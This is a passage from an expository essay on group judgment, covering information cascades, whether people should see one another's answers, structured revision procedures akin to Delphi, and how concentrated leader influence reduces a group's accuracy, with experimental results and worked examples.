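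In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) tested this on 606 people. An urn held ten balls, six of one color and four of the other. In each of twenty rounds, participants guessed the majority color and then saw a ball drawn from the urn. Some also saw the guesses of the others in their group, some saw the others' draws, and some saw both. Perfect reasoners working alone would be right 81% of the time by the last round. In groups, their accuracy would be as follows.

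| What each person sees besides their own draws | Group of four | Group of eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Others' guesses | 86% | 90% |
| Others' draws | 96% | over 99% |

Real participants did worse than this, but the pattern was similar. People who saw others' guesses were right more often by round 13 than people working alone were by round 20. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four when members saw only one another's guesses, but they were right about 10 percentage points more often when members also saw one another's draws. Twenty rounds can't confirm a theory about the very long run, but the results suggest that even early on, adding people helps little if they see only one another's conclusions.

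### What people do in cascade experiments

In the standard laboratory test, people choose once each, in order. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) gave each participant a private draw from one of two urns, asked them to predict publicly, in turn, which urn it came from, and paid them for correct predictions. When the early predictions favored one urn strongly enough to make following them rational, cascades usually formed.

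In a cascade experiment, participants paid only for their own accuracy have no reason to help those who answer later. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, also ran versions in which participants earned money if the group's majority was right, or if their own answer matched the others'. Paying for a correct majority gives early participants a reason to reveal a contrary signal, since it may save later participants from an error, while paying for matching answers gives them a reason to hide it. Participants behaved differently under these rules, and Hung and Plott observed substantial cascades when they rewarded conformity.

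Weizsäcker (2010) combined the data from thirteen cascade experiments and found that people follow others too little for their own good. On average, they went against their own signal only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, although they should have done so whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. In the example above, a person whose signal contradicts a lead of two faces odds of exactly 2 to 1 that the signal is wrong, so real people might well follow their own signal at that point and go on revealing their signals for longer than the model predicts. This makes them somewhat less accurate but helps everyone behind them. A 2013 re-analysis of a larger data set, which Agranov and colleagues cite, found a weaker tendency of the same kind.

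People also make the opposite mistake of giving too much weight to others' choices. Only the first few choices in a cascade contain information, but participants in an experiment by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2010) gave weight to the later ones too. Some participants received a stronger signal that should have been enough to break the cascade, but Zollman notes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that it didn't always break it. Real cascades may therefore start less easily than the model predicts but become harder to break as they grow.

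When people severely overcount repeated information, they would do better to ignore one another. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which people chose in groups of four after seeing all the previous groups' choices. Each group's choices largely repeated the information in earlier ones, so a perfect reasoner would sometimes have gone against the most recent choices to correct for the repetition. Participants hardly ever did this, and on average they would have been much more accurate if they had relied only on their own signals.

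Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, had people say in turn which of two answers was correct. Those who could see how many people had already chosen each answer were individually more accurate, but their majorities were wrong more often. In a second experiment, with larger groups online, early mistakes on easy questions disappeared as more people answered, but wrong majorities persisted on hard questions.

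### Telling a cascade from well-founded agreement

People may be unanimous with or without a cascade, so it is more useful to find out how they came to agree. A cascade requires that people chose in some order and learned from what others did, rather than from the evidence those others had. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, mention patients who turn down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them. If ten patients have refused a kidney, the eleventh needs to know how many had a medical reason and how many were following earlier refusals.

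The most direct test is to ask people privately for their independent impressions, which are what they would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, leaving out what others believe. In the worked example, about a third of the followers in a correct cascade have private signals against it, compared with two-thirds in a wrong one. With thirty followers, that is about ten people rather than twenty, a difference that would seldom be obscured by chance. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, similarly asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. Identical choices don't show whether people were ignoring their own signals or would have chosen differently if those signals had been stronger.

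The test of asking followers what they would have thought on their own fails if they never gathered any evidence. When evidence takes effort to collect, someone who expects to follow the others has little reason to collect it. Their answer is then a guess or a repetition of the consensus, and the group has less evidence than its members could have supplied.

Comparing separate groups can also help identify a cascade. In the worked example, two independent queues will settle on different options 32% of the time, while two groups that each pool a hundred signals will almost never disagree. If similar communities with little contact are each unanimous but hold opposite views, chance events early on probably determined the view of at least one of them. Agreement between them is some evidence against a cascade, provided they didn't all rely on the same source.

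People also conform because dissenters face punishment, because they benefit from using what everyone else uses, or because they dislike standing out. These kinds of agreement grow stronger as more people join, and new evidence may not change them. In theory, a little public evidence should unsettle a cascade, so a sudden collapse of opinion after a small disclosure suggests that there was one. But an agreement that survives a challenge may still be a cascade, because people in experiments treated long lines of followers as evidence.

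### Breaking a cascade

If people publish the evidence and reasoning behind their choices, others can count the evidence instead of the choices. Someone who writes "I chose A because the others did" lets later people know that this choice adds nothing. (Whether a member who defers has a duty to reveal contrary evidence is a separate question.)

A group that publishes its evidence need not hide its members' choices, because other people's conclusions can be a useful check on one's own reasoning. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, people who saw everyone's draws were right about 5 percentage points more often if they also saw everyone's guesses, even though a perfect reasoner would have learned nothing new from the guesses. They relied on others' guesses mainly when the draws were nearly balanced and it was hard to see which colour was ahead. In those cases, they picked the colour with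 more draws 79% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw only the draws.

When evidence is confidential or too hard to put into words, a group can ask people for probabilities instead of a choice between two options. In the worked example, a person facing a lead of two for A would report 89% for A with a supporting signal and 67% with a contrary one. The person would choose A in either case, but the probability shows which signal they had, so the group keeps gaining information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch cite a proof that groups generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range.

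Another remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices, which Banerjee points out everyone might agree to before knowing their place in the queue. If the first ten people in the worked example choose blind and everyone afterwards sees all the earlier choices, the eventual cascade is right 90% of the time instead of 80%. With twenty blind choices, it is right 95% of the time. The early people pay for this, since they lose the chance to follow, but the group gains overall. In a queue of a hundred, ten blind choices raise the average number of people who are right from about 80 to 87. (Having everyone estimate at once, and perhaps revise afterwards, raises further questions.)

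Whatever the group publishes has to be accurate, because everyone will rely on it. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) had 600 people in groups of four estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds, using a thermometer reading and one another's previous estimates. In some groups, the researchers altered the estimates slightly and separately for each reader. In others, they altered an estimate before it entered the shared record, so several people could see the same wrong number. The alterations were the same size, but groups with errors in the shared record spent more rounds clustered around a wrong temperature. People in those groups didn't follow their peers any more closely, but the influence did more damage because they received the same errors. This is a good reason to publish original data that others can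 check, and not only someone's summary of it.

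## Deciding whether people should see one another's answers

Someone who wants a group's estimate can collect answers privately, let people revise their answers after seeing everyone else's, or have the group discuss the question. Keeping answers private stops errors from spreading but also prevents people from learning from one another. Some experiments have found that communication makes groups less accurate, while others have found that it makes them more accurate. Much of this conflict goes away once we separate the accuracy of the members from the accuracy of their average, and check whether people answered on their own before seeing anyone else's answer.

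### Revising after seeing others' answers

The best-known experiment is the one with 144 Zurich students whose guesses were so skewed that the geometric mean was much more accurate than the ordinary mean. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, seated the students in separate cubicles, in groups of twelve, and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. On two questions, they learned nothing about the others' answers between rounds. On another two, they saw the group's average from the previous round, and on the last two, they saw every member's answers from all previous rounds. Students earned money for answers within 40% of the truth and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with others.

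When people saw others' answers, their estimates converged, but the group's average didn't get significantly closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues call this the social influence effect. They also found a range reduction effect, in which the truth moved from the middle of the group's answers towards the edge. To measure this, they counted the answers above and below the truth and took the smaller number. A group of twelve that splits evenly around the truth scores 6, and a group whose members all guess too low scores 0. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one. They called the third finding the confidence effect. People became surer of their answers than they did in the control condition, although the group's average was no better.

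The average's error fell slightly, mostly when people saw the group's average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to displaying the ordinary mean, which a few huge guesses had inflated. On the murder question, the first answers had an ordinary mean of 838 and a geometric mean of 174, while the true number was 198. The typical guess was therefore too low, and moving towards the displayed mean raised it.

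Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that individual answers in the same data had become more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that this follows from the crowd-error identity. If the spread of answers shrinks while the error of the average stays the same, the average individual error has to fall. They worried about an outsider who consults a panel of confident experts and assumes that the truth lies within the range of their answers.

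The four estimates in the first section were 98, 104, 116 and 122, and the truth was 100. If everyone learns that the average is 110 and moves two-thirds of the way towards it, the estimates become 106, 108, 112 and 114. Their variance falls from 90 to 10 and the average squared individual error falls from 190 to 110, but the average is still 10 too high. The truth was inside the range of answers before, and now it is below all of them. The two people who were closest to the truth have also moved away from it.

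The two sides agree about the data but differ over whose accuracy matters. Seeing one another's answers helps members who will act on their own answers, and it doesn't harm someone who uses only the average. But it misleads anyone who takes the narrow range of answers as a sign of precision.

### Who moves, and towards whom

The average stayed at 110 because everyone moved by the same fraction towards the same number. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) studied what happens when people differ in how far they move and in whose answers they see. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered alone, then had two chances to revise.

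In 13 groups of 40, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. In another 13 groups, one randomly chosen person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. People in eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

In the evenly connected groups, the average became more accurate in 12 of 13 cases. Its typical error fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers, while individuals' typical error fell from 0.99 to 0.76. In the control groups, the average's error barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. People further from the truth revised their answers more, even after allowing for how far they were from the average they saw. Becker and colleagues say this explains the improvement, because the more accurate people held on to their answers and so had more effect on everyone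 else's.

In the star-shaped groups, the result depended on the first answer of the person in the middle. The error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. The organizers couldn't have avoided this by choosing someone with a good record on the other questions, because accuracy on one type of question hardly predicted accuracy on another (average correlations of 0.04 and 0.03).

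The same four estimates can produce any of these results. In each row below, the people who move go two-thirds of the way.

| How people revise | New estimates | Average | Error of the average | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody moves | 98, 104, 116, 122 | 110 | 10 | 24 |
| Everyone moves towards the average | 106, 108, 112, 114 | 110 | 10 | 8 |
| Only the two least accurate move towards the average | 98, 104, 112, 114 | 107 | 7 | 16 |
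| Everyone moves towards the person who said 98 | 98, 100, 104, 106 | 102 | 2 | 8 |
| Everyone moves towards the person who said 122 | 114, 116, 120, 122 | 118 | 18 | 8 |

Three of the revised groups all have a range of 8, but their errors are 10, 2 and 18. Similarly, among the real groups, the spread of answers shrank by 43% in the evenly connected ones and by 42% in the star-shaped ones, so nobody could have told from the narrowing which groups had improved.

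The Zurich result is compatible with a modest improvement in the group average. The average in Becker and colleagues' experiment improved by about a tenth, which would be hard to detect with the 24 groups of twelve in each condition in Zurich, and Lorenz and colleagues did notice a slight fall in error there. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, individuals improved but the average stayed about the same, so it would be unwise to count on a better average.

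The effect of seeing others' answers also depends on what people's first answers were. In 21 of the 24 counting tasks that Becker and colleagues gave to evenly connected groups, the mean of the first answers was on the same side of the median as the truth, so the median could be expected to improve as people moved towards the mean. If most people had guessed too high at first, moving up towards an even higher mean would have made their answers worse. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends jointly on how concentrated influence is and how the first estimates are distributed. Mavrodiev and colleagues call the general question of whether influence helps or harms a crowd ill-defined, because the answer depends on how diverse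 and how accurate the group was at the start.

### Seeing others' answers before giving one's own

In both experiments, everyone committed to an answer before seeing any others. Forecasting and rating websites often let newcomers see earlier users' answers before giving their own.

The economists Zhi Da and Xing Huang (2020) studied the effect of seeing other people's forecasts on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' earnings. Users who looked at more of the existing forecasts put less weight on their own information. This made their forecasts more accurate but made the consensus less accurate, because it left out some of what they knew. Since users choose how much to look at, Da and Huang also arranged for Estimize to hide other people's forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users. Individual forecasts became less accurate as a result, and the consensus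 became more accurate. Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015.

Seeing earlier answers can make individual forecasts more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Suppose ten equally good analysts with independent evidence forecast one after another, and each one after the first gives equal weight to their own evidence and the average of the earlier forecasts. The tenth analyst's forecast is then about as accurate as an average of 3.4 independent forecasts, which is much better than working alone. But the first analyst's evidence makes up 35% of the group's final average instead of 10%, because every later forecast partly repeats it. The result is only as accurate as averaging 5.7 independent forecasts, instead of ten.

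If all ten had forecast in private first and then moved equally far towards the group's average, the average would have kept the full benefit of ten independent opinions. This explains much of the difference between the Estimize and laboratory results. The comparison is imperfect, though, because earnings forecasts differ from counting sweets in many other ways.

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, compared several ways of showing people one another's answers, using 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, from dog breeds to the results of basketball tournaments. About 1,700 people gave roughly 510,000 answers online. Before answering, they saw no other answers, the three most recent answers, the three answers given with the most confidence, or the crowd's consensus so far, which was the running median for numerical questions and the most popular choices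 for multiple-choice ones. In the table, a crowd at the 66th percentile did better than 66% of the people who answered alone.

| What people saw first | Crowd's percentile, numerical questions | Crowd's average relative error, numerical questions | Crowd's percentile, multiple choice | Crowd's share right, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66 | 0.22 | 60 | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 69 | 0.17 | 60 | 72% |
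| Three most confident answers | 67 | 0.16 | 59 | 71% |
| Consensus so far | 63 | 0.19 | 57 | 67% |

Showing the consensus lowered the crowd's rank on both kinds of question. It also reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions by five percentage points. The harm on numerical questions is less clear, because the crowd's average error was smaller than when people saw nothing. The consensus may have prevented some very bad answers, which weigh heavily in an average error, while making many decent ones slightly worse.

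The first three people to answer each question saw no one else's answers, so some crowds started badly by chance. Those crowds recovered when later people saw a few individual answers but, much as in a cascade, did not recover when later people saw the consensus. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* offers a likely reason. People in its experiment followed others considerably more when they saw an average than when they saw the separate estimates behind it. An average looks better informed than any one person's answer, and usually is, but it hides how much people disagreed.

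Simoiu and colleagues also measured how crowds did across whole subjects of twenty questions each. The crowd whose members didn't see one another's answers ranked at about the 86th percentile, far above its usual rank on a single question, because even good individuals did badly on some questions. Its advantage was smaller in subjects where the same people reliably did better than the rest, such as estimating countries' populations.

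### Discussion and debate

People who see only one another's numerical answers can't learn why others disagree with them. Navajas and colleagues (2018) tested discussion on a live audience of 5,180 people, who answered general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each, and finally revised their own answers. The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the first answers. The average of just four groups' answers, from twenty people in total, was more accurate than the average of the entire audience's first answers.

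In that design, people talked within their group of five but not with the other groups, so a persuasive speaker with a wrong answer could mislead only four others. In a single discussion among thousands, the same speaker could have misled many more. In informal talk, a confident, talkative person easily becomes the one everyone else listens to. Navajas and colleagues didn't include groups that exchanged only numbers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the arguments. Discussion also suits questions like the height of a tower, because people can build an estimate from facts that others can check.

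Hearing two opposing cases may help more than hearing one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development was true. People answered before and after reading a debate in which two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for an assigned answer and took questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The comparison is rough because the two conditions started at different levels of accuracy. The researchers had also arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, so they had more to correct than many groups would.

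When several people judged the same debate, a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, and none of the ways of combining several AI judges significantly improved accuracy. When similar judges deliberated, members of a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than members of a wrong minority switched to the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The opposite happened in panels of differing judges. A group that records only its final answer cannot tell whether some members were right at the start.

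Discussions also need someone to pass on what people said, and a mistake at that point reaches everyone. Salahshour and colleagues, whose temperature experiment compared errors in a shared record with errors that each reader saw separately, worked out how much this matters. Suppose each of $N$ people sees the average of the others' estimates, and random errors of variance $s^2$ creep in. If every reader receives each estimate with a separate error, the errors partly cancel, and their effect on the group's average information has variance

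$$\frac{s^2}{N(N-1)}.$$

If each estimate enters the record with one error that all its readers see, the variance is $s^2/N$. This is $N-1$ times as large as with separate errors, or three times in a group of four and 39 times in a group of forty. Separate errors sometimes helped people correct a mistake better than perfectly accurate messages did. GPT-based agents doing the same task became less confident when messages were noisy, but errors in the shared record harmed them less than they harmed people.

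### A procedure for answering, sharing and revising

A group can get most of the benefit of contact and still keep its independent answers by doing things in the following order.

1. Everyone answers privately, giving a number or a probability and a few lines of reasons. This takes minutes. It isn't worth doing if someone can simply look up the answer, or if a mistake would be cheap and easy to reverse.
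2. An organizer records the answers before anyone sees them. For a single decision that no later event will test, slips of paper will do. A lasting record is worth the trouble when the group will face more questions of the same kind, because it can then measure how strongly its members' errors are correlated.
3. Everyone sees all the reasons at the same time, in the writers' own words and preferably without names. Reading them is the expensive part. It has little value if people are guessing from an impression they can't explain, or if every answer on the list would lead to the same decision.
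4. Everyone revises privately. The organizer can skip this when only the average matters and nobody has learned anything new from the reasons. A second revision is seldom worthwhile unless new evidence has arrived, and Becker and colleagues found that people moved less the second time.
5. The organizer keeps both sets of answers. This costs almost nothing, unless people fear that someone will hold their first guesses against them. In that case it is better to store the answers without names, although the group then can't follow any one member's errors over time.

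The first set of answers contains people's independent impressions. The second contains their all-things-considered beliefs, which are usually the better guide for a member who has to act alone. If the two averages are close, it makes little difference which one the group uses. If they are far apart, the organizer should find out why people changed their answers. There is good reason to prefer the second average if people learned a fact that most of them hadn't known, and reason to go back to the first if they deferred to a well-known colleague. The first set also shows more accurately how much people disagreed.

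An organizer who has both sets of answers can also see who changed their mind. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a group's estimate by relying more on people who resist influence, which fits Becker and colleagues' finding that inaccurate people revise more. An organizer should be careful with this, since some people are just stubborn, and others will stop revising if they learn that changing their minds makes their answers count less.

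This procedure is closely related to the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts. In a typical Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. An organizer sends them the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, often with the reasons given by people outside that range. The experts then answer again, sometimes for several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for one senior expert to sway everyone else, and asking outliers for their reasons lets the others learn from them.

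Delphi's summary has two disadvantages. Any mistake the organizer makes in it reaches every expert, and it gives people a median when they might think harder about individual answers and reasons. Sending the original reasons first, and the numbers later or not at all, avoids both problems. Some organizers keep running rounds until the answers converge, but answers can converge on a wrong value. The group that moved to 106, 108, 112 and 114 would count as having converged, even though the true value was 100.

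## Limiting the influence of leaders

A group can collect good independent answers and still waste most of them if its members then listen mainly to one person. How much it wastes depends on each member's influence weight, which is the share of the group's final opinion that comes from that member's starting opinion. In a group of 100 with equal influence, each member's weight is 1%, but the person at the center of each of Becker and colleagues' star-shaped groups had far more than an equal share.

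### Repeated averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model from which influence weights can be calculated exactly. Everyone starts with an estimate. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates that they and their contacts held in the previous round. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change. If $T_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, and $x(t)$ is the list of estimates after $t$ rounds, then

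$$x(t)=T\,x(t-1)=T^t x(0).$$

If everyone can influence everyone else, at least through intermediaries, the estimates usually converge on a single number. (The exceptions are groups that go round in circles, such as two people who keep adopting each other's last estimate.) That number is a weighted average of the starting estimates, $\sum_i s_i x_i(0)$, and the $s_i$ are the influence weights. They add up to 1 and satisfy

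$$s_j=\sum_i s_i T_{ij}.$$

A person's influence is therefore the attention they receive, with attention from influential people counting for more. Google originally ranked web pages in much the same way, using the links they received.

Suppose that in each round Ana averages Ben's and Carol's previous estimates, Ben adopts Ana's, and Carol adopts Ben's. Only Ben listens to Ana, so $s_A=s_B$. Only Ana listens to Carol, and she gives Carol's estimate half the weight, so $s_C=s_A/2$. The weights sum to 100%, so they are 40% for Ana, 40% for Ben and 20% for Carol. If their first estimates are 90, 100 and 120, they end up agreeing on 100. Ana has as much influence as Ben, even though she has one listener and he has two, because Ben relies entirely on her estimate.

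People in this model never notice that they are hearing the same information again, which simplifies somewhat how real people behave. Zollman describes two experiments, one of them Becker's, in which group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of well-connected people, as the model predicts. But in a 2015 experiment by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, people with mostly local connections did better than people who all saw one another's answers, which the model does not predict. The model is probably a better guide to who has too much influence than to how much they have.

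### What a dominant leader costs

If the starting errors are independent and average zero, the final opinion has variance $\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of person $i$'s error. When everyone is equally well informed, the effective number of opinions is therefore

$$k=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

Suppose a leader has half the influence in a group of 100 equally informed people, and the other 99 share the rest equally. The leader contributes $0.5^2=0.25$ to the sum of squared shares, and the followers together contribute $99\times(0.5/99)^2\approx0.0025$. The effective number is $1/0.2525$, or about 4. Adding more followers hardly helps, because the leader's term stays at 0.25.

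| Leader's influence weight | Effective opinions, 100 people | Limit as followers are added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 55 | 100 |
| 20% | 22 | 25 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 3.96 | 4 |

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved the general result that, as a group grows, its final opinion converges on the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that the starting opinions are independent and unbiased. If people are also equally well informed, the variance of the final opinion is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Since the weights add up to 1, that sum is at least $s_1^2$ and at most $s_1$, where $s_1$ is the largest weight. The variance therefore shrinks to zero exactly when $s_1$ does.

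A leader can get half the influence without anyone paying them much attention. Suppose each of the 99 followers gives the leader 10% of their weight in each round and keeps 90% on their own estimate. The leader gives the followers 10% in total and keeps 90%. By Golub and Jackson's formula, the leader's influence is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.1}=0.5.$$

The followers all move towards the same leader, who barely moves towards any of them. Each follower may still feel quite independent, having moved only a tenth of the way in each round. If the leader adopted the followers' average in each round, the leader's influence would fall to 9% and the effective number of opinions would rise from 4 to 60.

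Counting someone's listeners can also miss a leader. Suppose people in a long line each give 75% of their weight to the person in front and 25% to the person behind. (The people at the two ends use their own estimate in place of the missing neighbor's.) Nobody has more than two listeners, but because opinions spread mostly from front to back, the person at the front ends up with about two-thirds of the influence. A line of any length is then equivalent to about two independent opinions.

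Golub and Jackson show that a large group avoids these problems if it meets two conditions. Small groups within it must not receive vastly more attention than they give, and they must give at least some attention to the rest of society. The speed of agreement does not show whether a group meets these conditions, because a group agrees immediately both when everyone copies one person and when everyone weights all members equally.

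Influence can also become concentrated because many people start with no opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends DeGroot's model to this case and finds that the outcome may reflect only a fraction of the available evidence, even in networks that would otherwise use all of it. The weight of a piece of evidence depends roughly on how many people it reaches before other evidence does, with well-connected people counting more. Someone who considers a new question early may therefore shape the final opinion without being especially prominent.

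### Copying a leader's vote

Leaders can reduce a group's accuracy more suddenly when the group votes. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied majorities whose members depend on one another. In their version with an opinion leader, each voter copies the leader with probability $d$ and otherwise judges alone, with probability $p$ of being right. They assumed the leader was exactly as accurate as everyone else, but later authors, including Spiekermann and Goodin (2012) in *Courts of many minds*, dropped that assumption.

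Suppose $p$ is above one half. When the leader is right, copying only adds to the correct votes, so a large majority will be right too. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has probability $(1-d)p$. A large majority can overrule the leader only if this is more than one half:

$$(1-d)p>\tfrac12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d<1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

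Above that threshold, the majority of a large group is right only when the leader is. The threshold is one sixth when $p=0.6$, and only 44% even when voters are right 90% of the time on their own.

Now suppose the leader is right 80% of the time and the voters' own judgment is right 60% of the time.

| Chance of copying the leader | Average member right | Majority of 101 right | Majority of an unlimited number right |
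| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Raising the chance of copying from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the average member's accuracy from 62% to 70% but lowers a large group's accuracy from nearly 100% to 80%. The drop is gradual in small groups and abrupt in large ones. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right 99.9% of the time when the chance of copying is 0.1, but 82% of the time when it is 0.2.

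Grofman, Owen and Feld gave an early version of this result, called "Think for Yourself, John", in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (1983). They note that when $p=0.6$ and members copy the leader one time in five, the majority is only as competent as the leader.

Groups that choose among more than two options can usually tolerate less copying. In *To Lead or to be Led* (2024), Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues derived a threshold of $\Delta p/(1+\Delta p)$, where $\Delta p$ is the probability that an average member privately supports the right option minus the probability that they support its strongest rival. With two options, $\Delta p=2p-1$ and the formula gives the same threshold as before. If people choose the right option 40% of the time and each of two wrong ones 30% of the time, the threshold is only 9%.

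Karge and colleagues treat a single leader as the worst case. Several leaders do as much harm only if they are always right or wrong together. Suppose half of all votes are copies, as in the last row of the table, but the copiers divide equally among three independent leaders who are each right 80% of the time. The majority of a large group is then right whenever at least two of the leaders are, which is 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single leader.

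### Leaders who know no more than anyone else

People can become leaders just because many others talk to them. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) extended their model, in which voters imitate one another and a few committed people, to networks of different shapes. In networks with a few highly connected members, votes were more strongly correlated and majorities were less accurate than in random networks. The well-connected members passed on whatever opinion they had last copied, and so many people copied them that their random errors spread widely. Majorities were more accurate in rings and other networks where people mostly talked to their neighbors, because an error in one place was less likely to reach the rest of the network.

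In every type of network, the majority did better than a single voter but worse than it would have done if voters had listened only to the committed people. These voters have no evidence or arguments to exchange, so the comparison measures only the harm from voters imitating one another and leaves out anything people might gain from a real discussion.

Automatic opposition to leaders is no remedy. Braha and de Aguiar also let voters sometimes adopt the opposite of an answer they encountered. In the earlier example, where three committed people are right and two are wrong, each imitator is right 60% of the time. If there are a thousand imitators and they react contrarily to the answers they encounter 1% of the time, their accuracy falls to about 52% by the paper's formula. At any fixed rate of contrarian reactions, accuracy approaches 50% as the electorate grows, because people repeatedly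 reverse the little information that reaches them.

### The royal family

Leaders can also determine which options a society keeps testing. In 1998, the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modeled people who choose repeatedly between options and learn from their own results and those of the people they watch. They called a few people whom everyone watches a "royal family." If the royal family has bad luck with the better option, the whole society may abandon that option permanently.

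Suppose an old treatment works half the time and a new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. Everyone thinks 60% is very slightly more likely, so they all try the new treatment once. They stand in a ring, and each person sees their own result, their two neighbors' results and the results of a royal family of four. Even if the new treatment is better, there is a 2.6% chance that it fails for all four royals. Everyone then sees at least four failures and at most three successes, so they all return to the old treatment. Because nobody tries the new one again, no further results can correct the mistake.

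The chance of this is at least 2.6% whether the ring contains a hundred people or a million. In a ring of a million, about 600,000 people would have had a success, but the same four failures would have outweighed what each of them saw. Without the royal family, a run of failures in one part of the ring would discourage only the people nearby.

Golub and Jackson explain that Bala and Goyal's society avoids this trap if each option has someone confident enough to keep trying it, and if everyone can learn of that person's results through some chain of observers. Stubbornness has the opposite effect in DeGroot's model, where one member who never changes their estimate eventually brings everyone else to it. It helps in Bala and Goyal's model because the person who keeps trying an option produces new results instead of only repeating an old opinion.

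### When leaders deserve their influence

The calculation for 100 people assumed that the leader knew no more than anyone else. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) explains that when people's errors are independent but differ in typical size $\sigma_i$, the most accurate final opinion weights each person in proportion to $1/\sigma_i^2$. A leader whose typical error is half everyone else's should therefore have four times an ordinary member's weight, or about 4% of the total in a group of 100.

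Giving the leader half the weight is ideal only if the leader's typical error is about a tenth of everyone else's. It is more accurate than an equal average only if the leader's error is below about 17% of everyone else's, whereas in a group of five the threshold is 68%. Very few people know enough to deserve half the influence over a large, well-informed community, though a small committee can easily have a member who deserves to dominate it.

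The same principle holds for votes. If voters are independent, the best weight for someone who is right with probability $p$ is proportional to $\log[p/(1-p)]$. Grofman and colleagues give the example of a group with two experts, who are each right 90% of the time, and three other people, who are each right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right just under 88% of the time, less often than either expert alone. The best weights in effect give each expert one vote and the other three a single vote between them, and the group is then right 93% of the time.

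How much power the best member should have also depends on how accurate the others are. If three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the best rule is to let the third person decide alone, since an equal vote would be right only 67% of the time. If the first person improves to 65%, an equal vote becomes the best rule and is right 72% of the time.

Groups might arrive at good weights without anyone imposing them. Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, studied a version of DeGroot's model in which people choose how much weight to keep on their own current estimate, caring only about the accuracy of their own final estimate. They proved that if people adjust their self-confidence one at a time, the group ends up with the best possible weights. Well-informed people hold on to their estimates, which gives them more influence,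 and people who receive more attention than their knowledge deserves compensate by changing their estimates more readily. Self-interest leads to this result because everyone ends up with the same estimate, so nobody can become more accurate at the group's expense.

That result depends on people knowing how accurate they and others are. Becker and colleagues' experiment showed that a leader's good record may not carry over to a new subject. If people mistake confidence or fame for accuracy, the same adjustments will give influence to the wrong members.

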